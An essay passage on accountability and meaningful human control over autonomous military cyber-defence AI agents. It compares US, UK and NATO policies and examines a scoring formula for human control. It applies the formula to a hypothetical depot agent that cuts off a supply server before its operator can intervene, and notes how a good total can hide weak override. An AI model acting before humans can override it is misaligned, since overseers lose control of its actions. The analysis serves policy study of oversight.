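Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, suggests a more informed version called an *advance control directive*. It is modelled on the medical document in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. A commander would work through the likely situations and authorise a system's actions in each. The commander who limited the depot's agent to 20 accounts an hour was writing something like this. Unlike a patient's decisions about their own body, a commander's directive exposes other people to risk, so those people should have a say in it. At the depot, they would include the supply officer.

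*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a book chapter from Cambridge University Press, argues that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap need not be a problem. Matthias accepts something similar for ordinary accidents. If a remotely driven vehicle falls into a hole on Mars during a sandstorm, nobody is to blame and society pays for the loss. The Army could treat an occasional late gearbox the same way, as long as somebody has to explain what happened and correct the cause. It could not reasonably tell the families of patients who died because an AI agent chose the wrong target that nobody is to blame.

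### What the United States, the UK and NATO say

Official policies all require human responsibility, but in different words. The Cove compares the main ones.

| | Standard for human involvement | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | The operator and the chain of command |
| UK | "Appropriate human oversight" | People whose responsibility the ministry must clearly establish |
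| NATO | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care" | "Clear human responsibility shall apply" |

The American standard comes from Directive 3000.09, which excludes cyber weapons. On who answers for harm, the Pentagon official quoted by NOTUS placed responsibility with people, "not within the software itself". That rules out blaming the agent, but leaves open how to divide responsibility between an operator who had a minute and a commander who had months. The official was also talking about lawful use, and isolating the supply server was lawful.

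The White House promises "clear lines of accountability" under the chain of command in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the June memorandum. The memorandum is narrower, making commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting free speech, privacy and civil liberties when their organisations use AI. It does not specify who answers for a mistaken disconnection.

The British standard comes from JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on AI. The ministry's wider policy, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, also refers to *meaningful human control*, the requirement that people keep enough understanding of a system, and influence over it, to answer for what it does. Together with the Secure by Design policy, which makes owners accountable for cyber risk, these documents give investigators at the depot a better starting point, because they could ask the agent's owner why nobody had rechecked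 the threshold after the update.

NATO adopted its AI principles in 2021 and revised them in 2024. They do not assign responsibility to a specific post, and NATO leaves each country to discipline its own soldiers. If an American AI agent isolated a server that a British unit relied on, the two governments would need to have agreed beforehand whose threshold for isolating a server applied and who would investigate.

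The Cove shows how easily allies can overlook this. In its scenario, an Australian commander has to use part of the 90 seconds to ask over the radio whether the strike follows the partner's standard or Australia's. It says that in practice, Australian commanders work to whatever standard the partner has built into the tool. All these countries still apply much the same law of war, so their policies differ mainly in procedures, training and audit.

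In September 2025, 42 states called for meaningful human control in a joint statement at the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Australia was not among them. There is no agreed test for meaningful human control, so it is hard to tell whether a particular system complies.

### Scoring meaningful human control

Nayak and colleagues try to supply such a test. They score a system from 0 to 1 on how well its operators understand it (*U*), can predict its targets (*P*), can override it (*O*), have time to intervene (*T*) and can audit it afterwards (*A*). The total is:

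Score = 0.25*U* + 0.25*P* + 0.30*O* + 0.10*T* + 0.10*A*

They compare it with a threshold that rises with the danger to civilians:

Threshold = 0.7π + 0.3 × (1 − 1 ÷ *R*)

π is the probability that the most civilian-looking target really is civilian, and *R* is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm. When *R* is 15, the threshold is 0.875 if π is 0.85 and 0.98 if π is 1.

Nayak and colleagues scored 11 past cyber operations that governments or security companies had attributed to states. The scores ranged from 0.19 to 0.66, all well below the threshold. Volt Typhoon scored highest, but it is a doubtful case because the group relies heavily on people typing commands, and Nayak and colleagues excluded other operations from their sample for that reason.

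They also looked for defensive AI systems that governments had disclosed, and found that in every one an analyst still decided on each action. This broadly matches Army Cyber Command's October account of its own agents. The finding doesn't cover secret systems, and Project Griffin may soon make it out of date. One of the examples, the National Security Agency's Turbine, also seems out of place, because documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe it as a system for automatically controlling large numbers of spying programs on other people's computers.

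Nayak and colleagues found no autonomous defensive system to score, so they invented one with a public legal review, a kill switch and outside audits. It scored 0.91, enough to pass unless its targets were almost certainly civilian. They call this the weakest claim in their paper. Lowering each of its scores by slightly more than 0.035 would make it fail at the 0.875 threshold.

Nayak and colleagues then had three copies of a language model score all the cases independently. The copies scored the invented system between 0.80 and 0.82, so it failed. They also scored every past operation lower than the researchers had. The copies' close agreement is weak evidence that human experts would agree, because copies of one model are likely to share the same biases. The researchers acknowledge that the check does not replace a human panel, and that they chose the weights and the value of *R* for illustration.

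The depot example shows another problem with the formula, which is that an agent can pass even though nobody has checked its new scores. Suppose the agent scores 0.5 for understanding, because nobody has studied the new version closely, and 0.5 for override, because it acts before the operator can stop it. It gets full marks for the rest, since staff can list its targets, reconnect the server before most trucks leave, and have outsiders inspect its records, so its total is 0.725. The supply server is military, so π is close to zero and the threshold falls to 0.28, which the agent easily passes.

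Nayak and colleagues warn that a good total can hide a failure in one part, so they also require a minimum for each part. The minimum for override is about 0.93, so the depot's agent fails after all. Almost any defence that works at machine speed would fail too. They recognise this problem and suggest that defensive systems might need a separate threshold, with less weight on override and more on prediction and audit. For the supply server, that threshold would also have to depend on the harm to the mission, which their formula leaves out.
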